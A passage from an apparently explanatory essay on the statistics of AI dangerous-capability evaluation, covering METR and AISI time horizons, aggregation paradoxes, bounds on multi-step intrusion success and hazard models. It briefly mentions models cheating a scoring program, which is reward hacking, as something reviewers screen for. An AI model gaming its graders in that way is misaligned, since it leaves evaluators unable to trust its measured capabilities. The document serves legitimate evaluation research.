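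| Model B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 43 of 100 |

Model B is better at both easy and hard tasks, yet model A has a much higher overall score because testers gave model A mostly easy tasks. This could happen by accident if two laboratories used different test sets, or if one model's long runs on hard tasks kept crashing and the testers left those runs out.

The usual remedy is to compare the models on the same mix of tasks. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, model A would score 55% and model B 62.5%. But the original combined score can be the better measure. Suppose the models chose their own targets, and model A got its easy tasks by picking poorly defended companies. Choosing well is part of what makes model A dangerous, and correcting for difficulty would remove it from the score. An evaluator has to decide whether the claim is about skill on a given task or about how often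 the model succeeds when it is free to choose its targets.

### Where to draw the boundaries

Census areas are also partly arbitrary. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, explains that merging small areas into larger ones (the scale effect) or redrawing boundaries while keeping roughly the same number of areas (the zoning effect) can change results. In Washington, D.C., the correlation between the number of white residents and the number of elderly residents differed only slightly, from 0.28 across block groups to 0.32 across the larger census tracts. But the average share of residents who were not white was 72% across census tracts and 56% across zip codes.

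The geographers Openshaw and Taylor named the modifiable areal unit problem and demonstrated it in a 1979 experiment. Across Iowa's 99 counties, they found a correlation of 0.3466 between the share of elderly residents and the Republican share of the vote. They then grouped the counties into larger zones in thousands of different ways and recalculated the correlation for each grouping. The results varied widely, and they varied more when there were fewer zones.

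*The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter, repeated the exercise with artificial data built to resemble Iowa's, starting from the same correlation. The correlation between one pair of variables ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across 1,000 random groupings into 45 zones. With ten zones, it ranged from −0.76 to 0.90, so someone free to choose the boundaries could have reported anything from a strong negative to a strong positive correlation.

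The problem also affects current research. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* (Lee, Rogers and Soifer, 2025) reports that the correlation between population density and the Democratic vote in 2020 varied greatly with the unit. Across congressional districts, the correlation ranged from almost perfectly negative in Idaho to almost perfectly positive in Minnesota. The Idaho result means little, because the state has only two districts and any two points lie on a straight line. A more worrying result comes from the paper's reanalysis of a study of the Brexit vote. With larger regions, which other researchers had also used, the link between import competition and support for leaving the EU was no longer statistically significant in some models.

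Researchers disagree about the remedy. Wong suggests repeating an analysis with several sets of areas and reporting the range of results. Lee and colleagues think checking one alternative set proves little and that researchers should above all justify the unit they chose. They recommend trying several sets mainly when no single unit is clearly right.

Both pieces of advice are useful in AI evaluation, because designers choose where the steps of a workflow begin and end. AISI divided its simulated network attack into 32 steps. Suppose a model completes 24 of them, or 75%, and then stops. Another designer might have merged the first 20 steps, which are mostly simple, into five. The same run would then score 9 out of 17, or 53%. The end-to-end result is a failure under either division. An evaluator who reports partial progress should therefore explain why the steps are divided as they are. The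 divisions are easier to justify if each step ends when an attacker gains something useful, such as an administrator's password.

### Two systems with the same step scores

Robinson's point about totals applies almost unchanged to AI evaluation. For example, testers might try two AI systems on 100 simulated company networks. Step A is to get into the network. Step B is to take over the main server, and the testers start the system inside the network for this step. Both systems pass step A on half of the networks and step B on half.

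| Networks on which the system | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes step A | 50 | 50 |
| Passes step B | 50 | 50 |
| Passes both | 50 | 0 |
| Passes neither | 50 | 0 |

System 1 passes both steps on the same 50 networks, so it could probably take control of half the companies. System 2 passes step A on one half and step B on the other, so it could take control of none. This might happen if small companies were easy to get into but kept their data on a well-protected cloud server, while large companies had strong outer defenses and careless security inside.

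The step scores alone are not enough to tell these systems apart. Multiplying the scores gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, which is wrong for both systems. Multiplication would be right only if passing step A on a network made a system neither more nor less likely to pass step B there. That assumption is as much about the targets as about the system, and the scores provide no evidence for it.

As with Duncan and Davis's method, the scores do set limits. If a system passes step A on a share a of the networks and step B on a share b, it passes both on a share of at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. Two scores of 50% give a range of 0% to 50%. Two scores of 90% give a range of 80% to 90%, which may be precise enough for a decision, though each further step in a workflow can widen it.

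The testers may not need a new experiment to count the overlap if they kept a record of which networks each system passed. A report that gives only the two percentages omits this information and leaves its readers in the same position as someone who has only census totals. Publishing the result for every target would take little effort, but it would not have helped with AISI's scores for Mythos Preview, because the puzzles were separate from the simulated network and there was no overlap to count.

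### Correlations across models and within one model

Evaluators may also substitute a cheap test for an expensive one because models that score high on the cheap test do well on the expensive one. Whether this works depends on the claim the test is meant to support. In another invented example, testers give each of three models 100 simulated companies. For each company, the model first tries a puzzle based on the company's software, then starts fresh and tries to take over the company's network.

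| | Puzzles solved | Networks taken over | Takeover rate where it solved the puzzle | Takeover rate where it failed the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Middle model | 50 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Strong model | 80 | 70 | 70% | 70% |

Across the three models, the correlation between puzzle scores and takeovers is 1. Within any one model it is 0, because the model takes over a network just as often whether or not it solved the puzzle for that company. If the testers pool all 300 pairs of results, Robinson's formula gives a correlation of about 0.24, all of which comes from differences between the models.

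A pattern like this could arise because newer models are better at nearly everything. Any two skills that improve from one generation to the next will correlate across models, even if neither depends on the other. A government deciding which of several models to examine first can still reasonably start with the one that scores highest on the puzzles, since its question and the data are both about models. Robinson's objection to using group correlations for claims about individuals doesn't apply here.

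The correlation is much less useful to a company that wants to know which of its networks are at risk. In the example, a model's failure on the puzzle for the company's software should not reassure it. The correlation is also a poor guide to what would happen if a developer trained the puzzle skill out of a model, because the model may not have been using that skill to take over networks. Heavy training on puzzles could also raise a new model's puzzle score without making it better at intrusions, and the correlation across earlier models would then overstate the danger.

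### Where the analogy fails

Evaluators can often run the joint experiment, which someone working from census data can't do. AISI could run its whole simulated attack, whereas nobody can rerun the 1992 election without the secret ballot. When such a test is affordable and safe, there is little reason to estimate its result from separate steps. Evaluators can also repeat an attempt with one condition changed to see the effect.

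Sometimes evaluators, like the census user, cannot directly observe what they want to draw conclusions about. For biological weapons, they have only proxy tasks. The history of ecological inference is most relevant in these cases. It suggests that evaluators should start with the range of conclusions the evidence allows and state any assumption they add to narrow it. Freedman's criticism of King also applies here, since a method that gave the right answer on problems with known solutions may still fail on the next one without warning.

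The other difference is that a workflow's success rate has no fixed arithmetic relation to the success rates of its steps. A state's illiteracy rate is exactly the average of its residents' results, and Goodman's and King's methods both depend on this kind of relation. They therefore can't turn step scores into an end-to-end success rate, however good the data. Studies that use lists of tasks to estimate how many jobs AI could automate have a similar difficulty, because a job is not simply the sum of its tasks.

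What a model does early in an intrusion can also make the later steps easier or harder, whereas recording a person's birthplace in a census doesn't change whether that person can read. So the model's conditional step rate (how often it succeeds at a step after doing all the earlier ones itself) can be higher or lower than its isolated step rate, which is measured from a clean start.

Even the limits in the two-system example are therefore certain only for how often a system passes both separate tests on the same network. How often it would complete the real sequence could fall outside them. System 2 passed both tests on none of the networks, but it might still take over some of them if getting in gave it information that the testers' prepared starting point had left out. System 1 might take over fewer than 50 if its break-ins set off alarms. Census researchers do not face an equivalent problem,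 and testers can measure its size only by running the whole sequence.

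## Scoring separate tasks and summarizing the scores

Testers can give every new model the same large set of atomic tasks, called a suite, but they can't run a full simulated attack after every model update. To turn hundreds of passes and failures into one number, testers must make several choices, each of which discards information needed to support some claims.

### How METR builds and scores its tasks

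The best-known suite belongs to METR, which uses it to track how well models do software work. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from seconds to more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a scoring program that returns a pass or a fail.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that takes at least one to two weeks. Testers first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose its supporting software and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model six times on every task in a separate test set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, since a model can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without solving the problem.

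METR also pays skilled professionals to do the same tasks and times them. It combines the times of successful attempts with a geometric mean, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

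### Four summaries of the same results

The invented results below are for three models on a suite of hacking puzzles split into four groups of equal size.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short web puzzles | 80% | 100% | 50% |
| Long web puzzles | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Short cryptography puzzles | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Long cryptography puzzles | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Plain average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

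The plain average doesn't distinguish the three models, and it depends on the mix of puzzles, as in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox.

Scores by difficulty level separate model C, which does equally well on short and long puzzles, from models A and B. Models A and B still look identical because both score 80% on short puzzles and 20% on long ones.

Only the scores by category show that model B is much stronger on websites. In a danger evaluation, the most dangerous category is usually the one where the model scores highest, because an attacker will use the model for what it is good at. A company that runs a public website should worry more about model B than about model A. But picking the highest of many category scores exaggerates the model's ability. A model with a true success rate of 50% in each of ten categories, tested on ten puzzles per category, will typically score 7 or 8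 out of 10 in its best category by luck alone.

The fourth summary is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its unit is intuitive, which is probably why it became so popular. But it depends only on the length of each task and whether the model passed, so Models A and B have the same time horizon.

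### From a success curve to a time horizon

METR assumes that a model's success rate falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer, with length measured on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, going from 10 minutes to 20 is as big a step as going from 10 hours to 20. The probability p of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Fitting the curve to a model's results gives h and β. The formula is easier to read in terms of the odds of success, p/(1 − p):

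p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds are 1 and the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls with length. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

Suppose the short puzzles in the table take an expert 15 minutes and the long ones take 240 minutes. Model A's odds of success are then 4 at 15 minutes and 1/4 at 240 minutes. The curve that fits both has h = 60 minutes and β = 1. Model A therefore has a 50% time horizon of one hour, although it never attempted a one-hour puzzle. Its 80% horizon is 60 × 1/4, or 15 minutes. A model with the same h but a steeper curve (β = 2) would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

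Model C has no time horizon because its curve is flat at 50%, so any length would fit equally well. A horizon is informative only where the time a task takes humans predicts whether a model succeeds, and often it doesn't. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found little relation between the two for video understanding. In METR's software suite, Nguyen and Fithian found a strong relation overall but almost none between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for AI systems. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold.

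The formula also gives model A a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds, but the suite can't support that estimate. METR (2026) estimated that measuring reliability at that level would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks would have to be faulty, because otherwise the faults alone would keep every model below 99%.

### What counts as a similar task

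AISI estimates the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, and explains that the model, if limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, would complete about four in five of the cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI limits this claim to tasks "similar to those in our narrow cyber suite."

In statistical terms, "similar" means drawn from the same population of tasks as the suite. Nobody has a list of that population, so a reader has to check whether a new task has the features that the suite's tasks share. AISI's tasks are self-contained problems in finding and exploiting weaknesses, which is only part of what an attacker does. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, and none requires working with another person.

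The people METR timed also knew nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. An employee who knows the code might need 20 minutes for the same task, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do two hours of that employee's work.

Testing a different kind of task can change the result a lot. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models misread the screen.

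METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can run unattended. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

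### The 2026 estimates from METR and AISI

METR's estimates of the 50% horizon have risen fast, from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models in March 2025, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026. In May 2026, METR warned that its suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer tasks and some that need judgment. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

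AISI focuses on 80% horizons for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. With any single model left out, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did far better than the trend predicted. As of May, AISI could not tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

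The two organizations' horizons are not directly comparable. AISI's 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is for 80% success, while the two hours that METR first estimated for the same model is for 50%. If the model's curve had β = 1, its 80% horizon on METR's tasks would be about 30 minutes, so the choice of success rate could account for most of the gap.

AISI's suite also has too few difficult tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Testers can only locate an 80% horizon if success falls below 80% on longer tasks, and for these models it hardly falls at all. The fitted curve has to extend past the longest task, so the upper end of the estimate is very uncertain.

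The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and has only a few timings for the six longest. It relies on expert estimates for the rest.

Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A fixed limit also makes this year's models comparable with last year's. But AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do, so although a horizon measured under it is good evidence about the rate of progress, it is poor evidence for ruling out a capability.

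### How much the analysis changes the answer

In March 2026, METR lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% after correcting a mistake in its calculations. Its software had penalized steep curves, so every fitted curve was a little too shallow. A strong model passes nearly every task in the suite, and a shallower curve fitted to those high scores falls to 50% at a longer task length.

METR then tried other defensible choices on the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

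| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Falls to about 7 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Falls by 10–15% |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | Falls by perhaps 25–40% |

The first of these changes makes the model's results strictly better, yet its horizon falls by a quarter. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallow, and without them it drops much more steeply. But the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.

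METR traced the drop on private tasks to a handful of public optimization problems, which moved the headline figure by 40%. The model is especially good at this kind of work. The drop might also suggest that the model had memorized the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

All these results fall within the original estimate's wide 95% interval, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

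METR's estimates changed when it updated its task suite in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising others. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, mainly because of the different tasks and random variation between runs. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. Like the geographers who redrew Iowa's zones, METR got a different result from a different grouping, though it had good reasons for its changes.

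Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend would be wrong, however, if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

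### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that a model has an even chance on each task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours, falls between these two cases. METR found that, on tasks of about that length, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the others.

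This matters for security because attackers can try again. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each task, ten independent attempts at a task would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. GPT-5, however, would solve only around two-thirds of the tasks even with unlimited retries, because retrying helps only with the middle third, which it solves some of the time. It solves another third every time, and an attacker who can recognize such targets will choose them. The 50% average therefore overstates the danger to some targets and understates it for others.

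Differences in difficulty also complicate the 80% horizon. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on easy one-hour tasks, 80% on typical ones and 10% on hard ones. If the three kinds are equally common, its success rate on a random one-hour task is 63%, so "80% at one hour" is true only of typical tasks.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that because of this problem METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR had reported about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Moss estimated under one minute for a random task. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects the differences, because they fit it to all tasks of a given length together. Moss then withdrew the description of METR's figure as applying to typical tasks.

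A statistician who works with METR used Moss's definition and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss got horizons ten times shorter. The results probably differ because Moss's analysis treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The tenfold correction therefore looks doubtful, but an evaluator should still say whether a success rate applies to a typical task or a randomly chosen one.

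### Why related tasks count for less

Suites often contain families of similar tasks, such as five puzzles built around the same type of web flaw. A model that solves one will probably solve the others, so five passes are weaker evidence than passes on five unrelated puzzles. A standard formula gives the number of unrelated tasks that would be equally informative about the average, called the effective sample size:

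n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of tasks, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. Every task counts separately if ρ is 0, and each family counts as a single task if ρ is 1.

A set of 100 puzzles in 20 families of five, with ρ = 0.5, has an effective sample size of 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33. For a model that scores 50%, the 95% margin of error is ±17 percentage points, compared with ±10 if the puzzles were unrelated. Doubling the size of each family would add 100 puzzles but raise the effective sample size only to about 36, and adding more puzzles to those families could never raise it above 40. Adding 20 new families of five instead would raise it to about 67.

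METR's 228 tasks come from 79 families, or about three per family. If ρ were 0.5 and the families were equal in size, the tasks would give about as much information as 117 unrelated tasks. The actual number would be somewhat lower because the families range in size from one task to 20.

Large families can also distort the score. Suppose a model passes all 20 password puzzles in one family and four of 20 unrelated puzzles, each in a family of its own. It scores 60% if every puzzle counts equally, but 24% if every family does. METR compromises by dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, which would give 35% here. The choice matters much less on METR's real data, where dropping the weights changes horizons by under 10%.

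Repeated runs of one task are also correlated. When one model ran the same task several times, the runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this share would be about 60% if the runs were independent. METR accounts for both kinds of correlation in its margins of error by repeatedly resampling task families, then tasks, then runs.

For the same reason, Mythos Preview's perfect record on AISI's six longest tasks doesn't by itself establish even 80% success on long tasks. AISI sampled only six tasks, however many attempts it made, and a model that could solve 61% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six.

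### The case for separate tasks

Despite these problems, atomic tasks have big practical advantages over longer tests. They need far fewer tokens, since AISI allows 2.5 million for a puzzle and up to 100 million for an attempt at a simulated network. AISI also has many puzzles but only two such networks, too few to estimate a time horizon. Every model starts a puzzle from the same state, so testers can repeat the test exactly and compare models task by task.

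Scoring separate tasks also gives more precise results. Mythos Preview originally completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65% on that network. Even the 100 related puzzles in the example above give a narrower range.

Separate tasks are particularly useful for early warning. Before any model had completed The Last Ones, every model's end-to-end success rate was zero, so that rate couldn't be used to tell which models were getting close, but puzzle scores were already rising. Trends in these scores are also similar across organizations. AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks is close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software results, although the two suites and their human times are different.

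A warning system of this kind needs a steady supply of harder tasks, and these are expensive. Timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Evaluators can limit the cost by using the suite mainly to decide when a model needs a fuller test. For that purpose, the suite needs only enough hard tasks to show that a model is improving. Evaluators should begin the fuller test well before scores approach 100%, because near 100% a much more capable model would get almost the same score.

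## Estimating a whole workflow from its steps

When a full workflow is too expensive or too dangerous to run, an evaluator may try to use scores on the separate steps to calculate how often a system would complete it, usually by multiplying the scores.

For one kind of step score, multiplying is exactly right. Suppose a system makes 100 attempts at an intrusion. In 80 of them it gets into the network, and in 60 of those 80 it goes on to take over the server. The conditional step rates are 80% and 75%, and their product is 60%, the share of attempts that did both. The rule is the same for any number of steps:

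P = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

P is the end-to-end success rate, and each c is the success rate at one step among attempts that passed every earlier step. The rule holds whether or not the steps are independent.

But testers who have conditional step rates have usually run the whole workflow already and can count the successes. Testers who haven't run it have isolated step rates, measured from starting points they prepared themselves. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls the idea that a system does no better in real use than it did from those prepared starting points the "transport assumption". Tests of the separate steps can't check this assumption.

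### The limits that step scores set

Suppose testers try every step from a clean start on the same set of targets, and the system passes step i on a share pᵢ of them. These shares limit the share of targets on which it passes every step, even if nobody knows how the successes overlap.

The upper limit is the lowest step rate, because a system can't pass all the steps on more targets than it passes the hardest one. For the lower limit, count the failures. The system fails step i on a share 1 − pᵢ of the targets. The failures spoil the most targets if no two of them fall on the same one, and then they spoil a share equal to the sum of all the failure rates. What remains is 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ), which equals Σpᵢ − (n − 1). Together, the limits are:

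max(0, Σpᵢ − (n − 1)) ≤ P ≤ the lowest pᵢ

These are the Fréchet bounds. They extend the two-step limits in the earlier example, and Duncan and Davis's reasoning about census totals, to a chain of any length.

If a system succeeds at each of 32 steps 99% of the time, the bounds on its success rate for the whole workflow are 68% and 99%. At 95% per step, they are 0% and 95%, a range too wide to be much use. The lower bound is above zero only if the failure rates add up to less than 100%, so for a long workflow the bounds are useful only when the system almost never fails a step. Like the two-step bounds, they apply only to separate tests, so the success rate of real attempts can fall outside them.

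### Five steps at 80%

If five steps each have an 80% success rate, the bounds on the whole workflow's success rate are 0% and 80%. The table gives four ways the steps might be related, all with every step succeeding 80% of the time when tested in isolation.

| How the steps are related | Calculation | End-to-end success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each step is an independent 80% chance | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
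| Half the targets are easy (100% per step) and half are hard (60%) | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵ | 54% |
| The system inherits its own errors, and its rate falls to 70% after the first step | 0.8 × 0.7⁴ | 19% |
| The system can retry each step once, with an independent chance | (1 − 0.2²)⁵ | 82% |

When targets differ in difficulty, the system's successes are concentrated on the easy ones, so it completes more full sequences than the product of its average step success rates would predict. In this case, the success rates at each step, among runs that reached it, are 80%, 85%, 89%, 93% and 95%. These rates rise because the hard targets drop out early, although someone watching the full runs could mistake the rise for an improvement in the system's ability, which stays constant.

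Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme case in which a single hidden cause decides every step. For example, a model might either refuse or cooperate for a whole session. If it cooperates in 10% of sessions and always succeeds when it does, it passes each of two steps 10% of the time and passes both 10% of the time. Multiplying the two step rates would give an estimate of 1%.

Errors carried over from earlier steps have the opposite effect. A model that records the wrong machine address in step one will waste effort in step three, and one that fills its notes with failed commands may lose track of the goal. Testers who start step three from a tidy set of notes remove these problems, so they measure a higher success rate than the model would reach alone.

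The retry case gives 82%, slightly above the upper bound of 80%, because the bound applies to single tries. With two independent tries at each step, a system passes each step 96% of the time. How much retries help in practice depends on the target. A wrong password may have no consequences, or it may lock the account and alert the security team.

Several of these effects can occur in one intrusion, and the step scores don't show which is largest. The 33% estimate is right only if the effects are absent or happen to cancel out.

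### Other routes and repeated attempts

A product of step rates also assumes one route and one attempt. For a workflow with several routes to the goal, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the chance that at least one works:

P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₖ)

Each term is the success rate of one complete route, and the formula assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. With ten routes at 10% each, it gives a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If one well-configured firewall determines whether any of the ten will work, the true figure could be as low as 10%.

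Treating routes that share steps as independent overstates the attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker can get into the network in two ways, each with an 80% chance of working, and must then complete the same four steps, each also with an 80% chance. At least one way in works 96% of the time, so the end-to-end rate is 0.96 × 0.8⁴, or 39%. An evaluator who treats these as two separate five-step routes at 33% each will get 55%, because that calculation gives the attacker a second try at the four shared steps.

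An attacker can also repeat the whole attempt. In the independent case, ten attempts at the five-step workflow succeed at least once 98% of the time. When half the targets are easy and half are hard, ten attempts succeed at least once on 78% of targets. The mixed case looked more dangerous than the independent one for a single attempt (54% against 33%), but it is less dangerous after ten, because repetition doesn't help on targets where the system has already succeeded.

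The chance of completing a workflow also depends heavily on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. Suppose a workflow has four independent steps, each with a 1% chance of success per try, and the attacker can make 100 tries in total, each at a single step. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, finishing takes four successes in a row, and the chance is about 1 in a million. If the attacker keeps completed steps, any four successes are enough, and the chance is about 1 in 54. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the chance also grows differently in the two cases as the number of tries increases. While success remains rare, doubling the number of tries roughly doubles the chance in the first case but can multiply it by up to 16 in the second.

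A network intrusion is usually in between. An attacker who has stolen a password keeps it after a crash, but may lose everything if a defender notices and resets the accounts.

### Ord's constant-hazard model

The independent case has a continuous version, in which a task is a long series of tiny steps and the system must pass all of them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this could explain METR's results on software tasks. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute of work, given no failure so far, with minutes measured by how long the task takes a human. If the hazard rate is constant, the success rate S on a task of length t is:

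S = 0.5^(t/h)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and it acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. A system with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which would explain why a system that can do one day's work may fail at two.

The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate from the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of about an hour, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error of METR's figure of 15 minutes. Ord found that the model fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve did, although it has one adjustable parameter and METR's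 has two.

A constant hazard fitted human results less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which implies a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20% of those. Perhaps people are better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes. Ord noted that averaging over people of different ability could also explain the gap.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change during a task:

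S = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports estimates of k that are below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. On this reading, systems do better on very long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts and worse on very short ones.

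The withdrawal may have been premature. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that the hazard measured across a whole suite of tasks can fall even if the hazard within every task is constant. As tasks get longer, the successes come increasingly from tasks that are easy for their length, which is the same effect that made the conditional step rates rise in the example of easy and hard targets. Zhao proves that METR's S-shaped curve could arise entirely in this way whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was almost exactly a quarter.

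Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard, passing a one-hour version twice is as likely as passing a two-hour version once, since both require two hours without failure. This remains true on average when tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. If the hazard falls during a task, failure is less likely in the second hour of the long task than in the first, so passing the short task twice should be less common than passing the long one once. If the hazard rises, it should be more common.

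When Zhao applied this test to METR's runs, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer data, nine of the ten strongest models also showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with real people. Even a solid finding of a rising hazard would not show whether errors accumulate during a task or whether a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an AI system. Distinguishing between these explanations would take experiments with the same task at several lengths.

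The choice of curve matters most at high success rates, which METR's suite can't measure reliably. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve.

### Milestones and expert best-of-N

In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers led by Mary Phuong estimated success rates on dangerous tasks that their models never completed, such as setting up their own infrastructure. They divided each task into ordered milestones, ran the model ten times from a prepared state at the start of each milestone, and multiplied the estimated success rates.

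Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reexamined a result from a four-milestone task called "Implement paper," in which two versions of Gemini 1.0 failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. The DeepMind team calculated a 97.5% probability that a complete attempt would succeed less than once in 2,700 tries. If the 40 failures had instead been attempts at the whole task, the same kind of calculation would have shown only that the success rate was below about 9%. The milestone estimate is more precise because the team assumed that the success rates for the four milestones multiply.

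The DeepMind figure was also for one complete attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many tries an agent could make before its chance of finishing exceeded 1%, again at 97.5% confidence, where each attempt at a milestone counted as one try. The record supported at least 169 tries if every failure sent the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent kept its progress. Both figures also depend on the transport assumption, which the record can't confirm.

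When a model got stuck on a milestone, the DeepMind team used expert best-of-N. The model proposed N possible next actions, and the researchers ranked them by how likely the model was to produce them. A human expert then picked the first one that would make progress, and the model continued from there. The further down the list the expert had to go, the more help the model had received. Picking the option in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. This corresponds to a probability of 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third, and the estimate for the whole task is the product of these probabilities.

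The obvious flaw in this conversion is that every action halves the estimate, even when the model's first suggestion is always right, so a task of ten trivial actions scores 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues published an analysis of both methods later in 2024. On one very simple task, which mostly involved doubling a number repeatedly, the model succeeded in 96% of full runs, but expert best-of-N estimated its success rate at 0.4%.

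The milestone method did better in the same analysis, at least under controlled conditions. The researchers built ten small tasks and ran each one 100 times from start to finish. When they counted a run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in the set order, the milestone estimate was consistent with the measured rate on nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run that ended with the right answer, the method clearly underestimated success on seven of the ten. In a puzzle hunt through a series of folders, it predicted a 39% success rate, but the model reached the right answer 79% of the time. Models sometimes reached the right answer by skipping milestones, guessing, or solving the problem in a way the designers hadn't foreseen.

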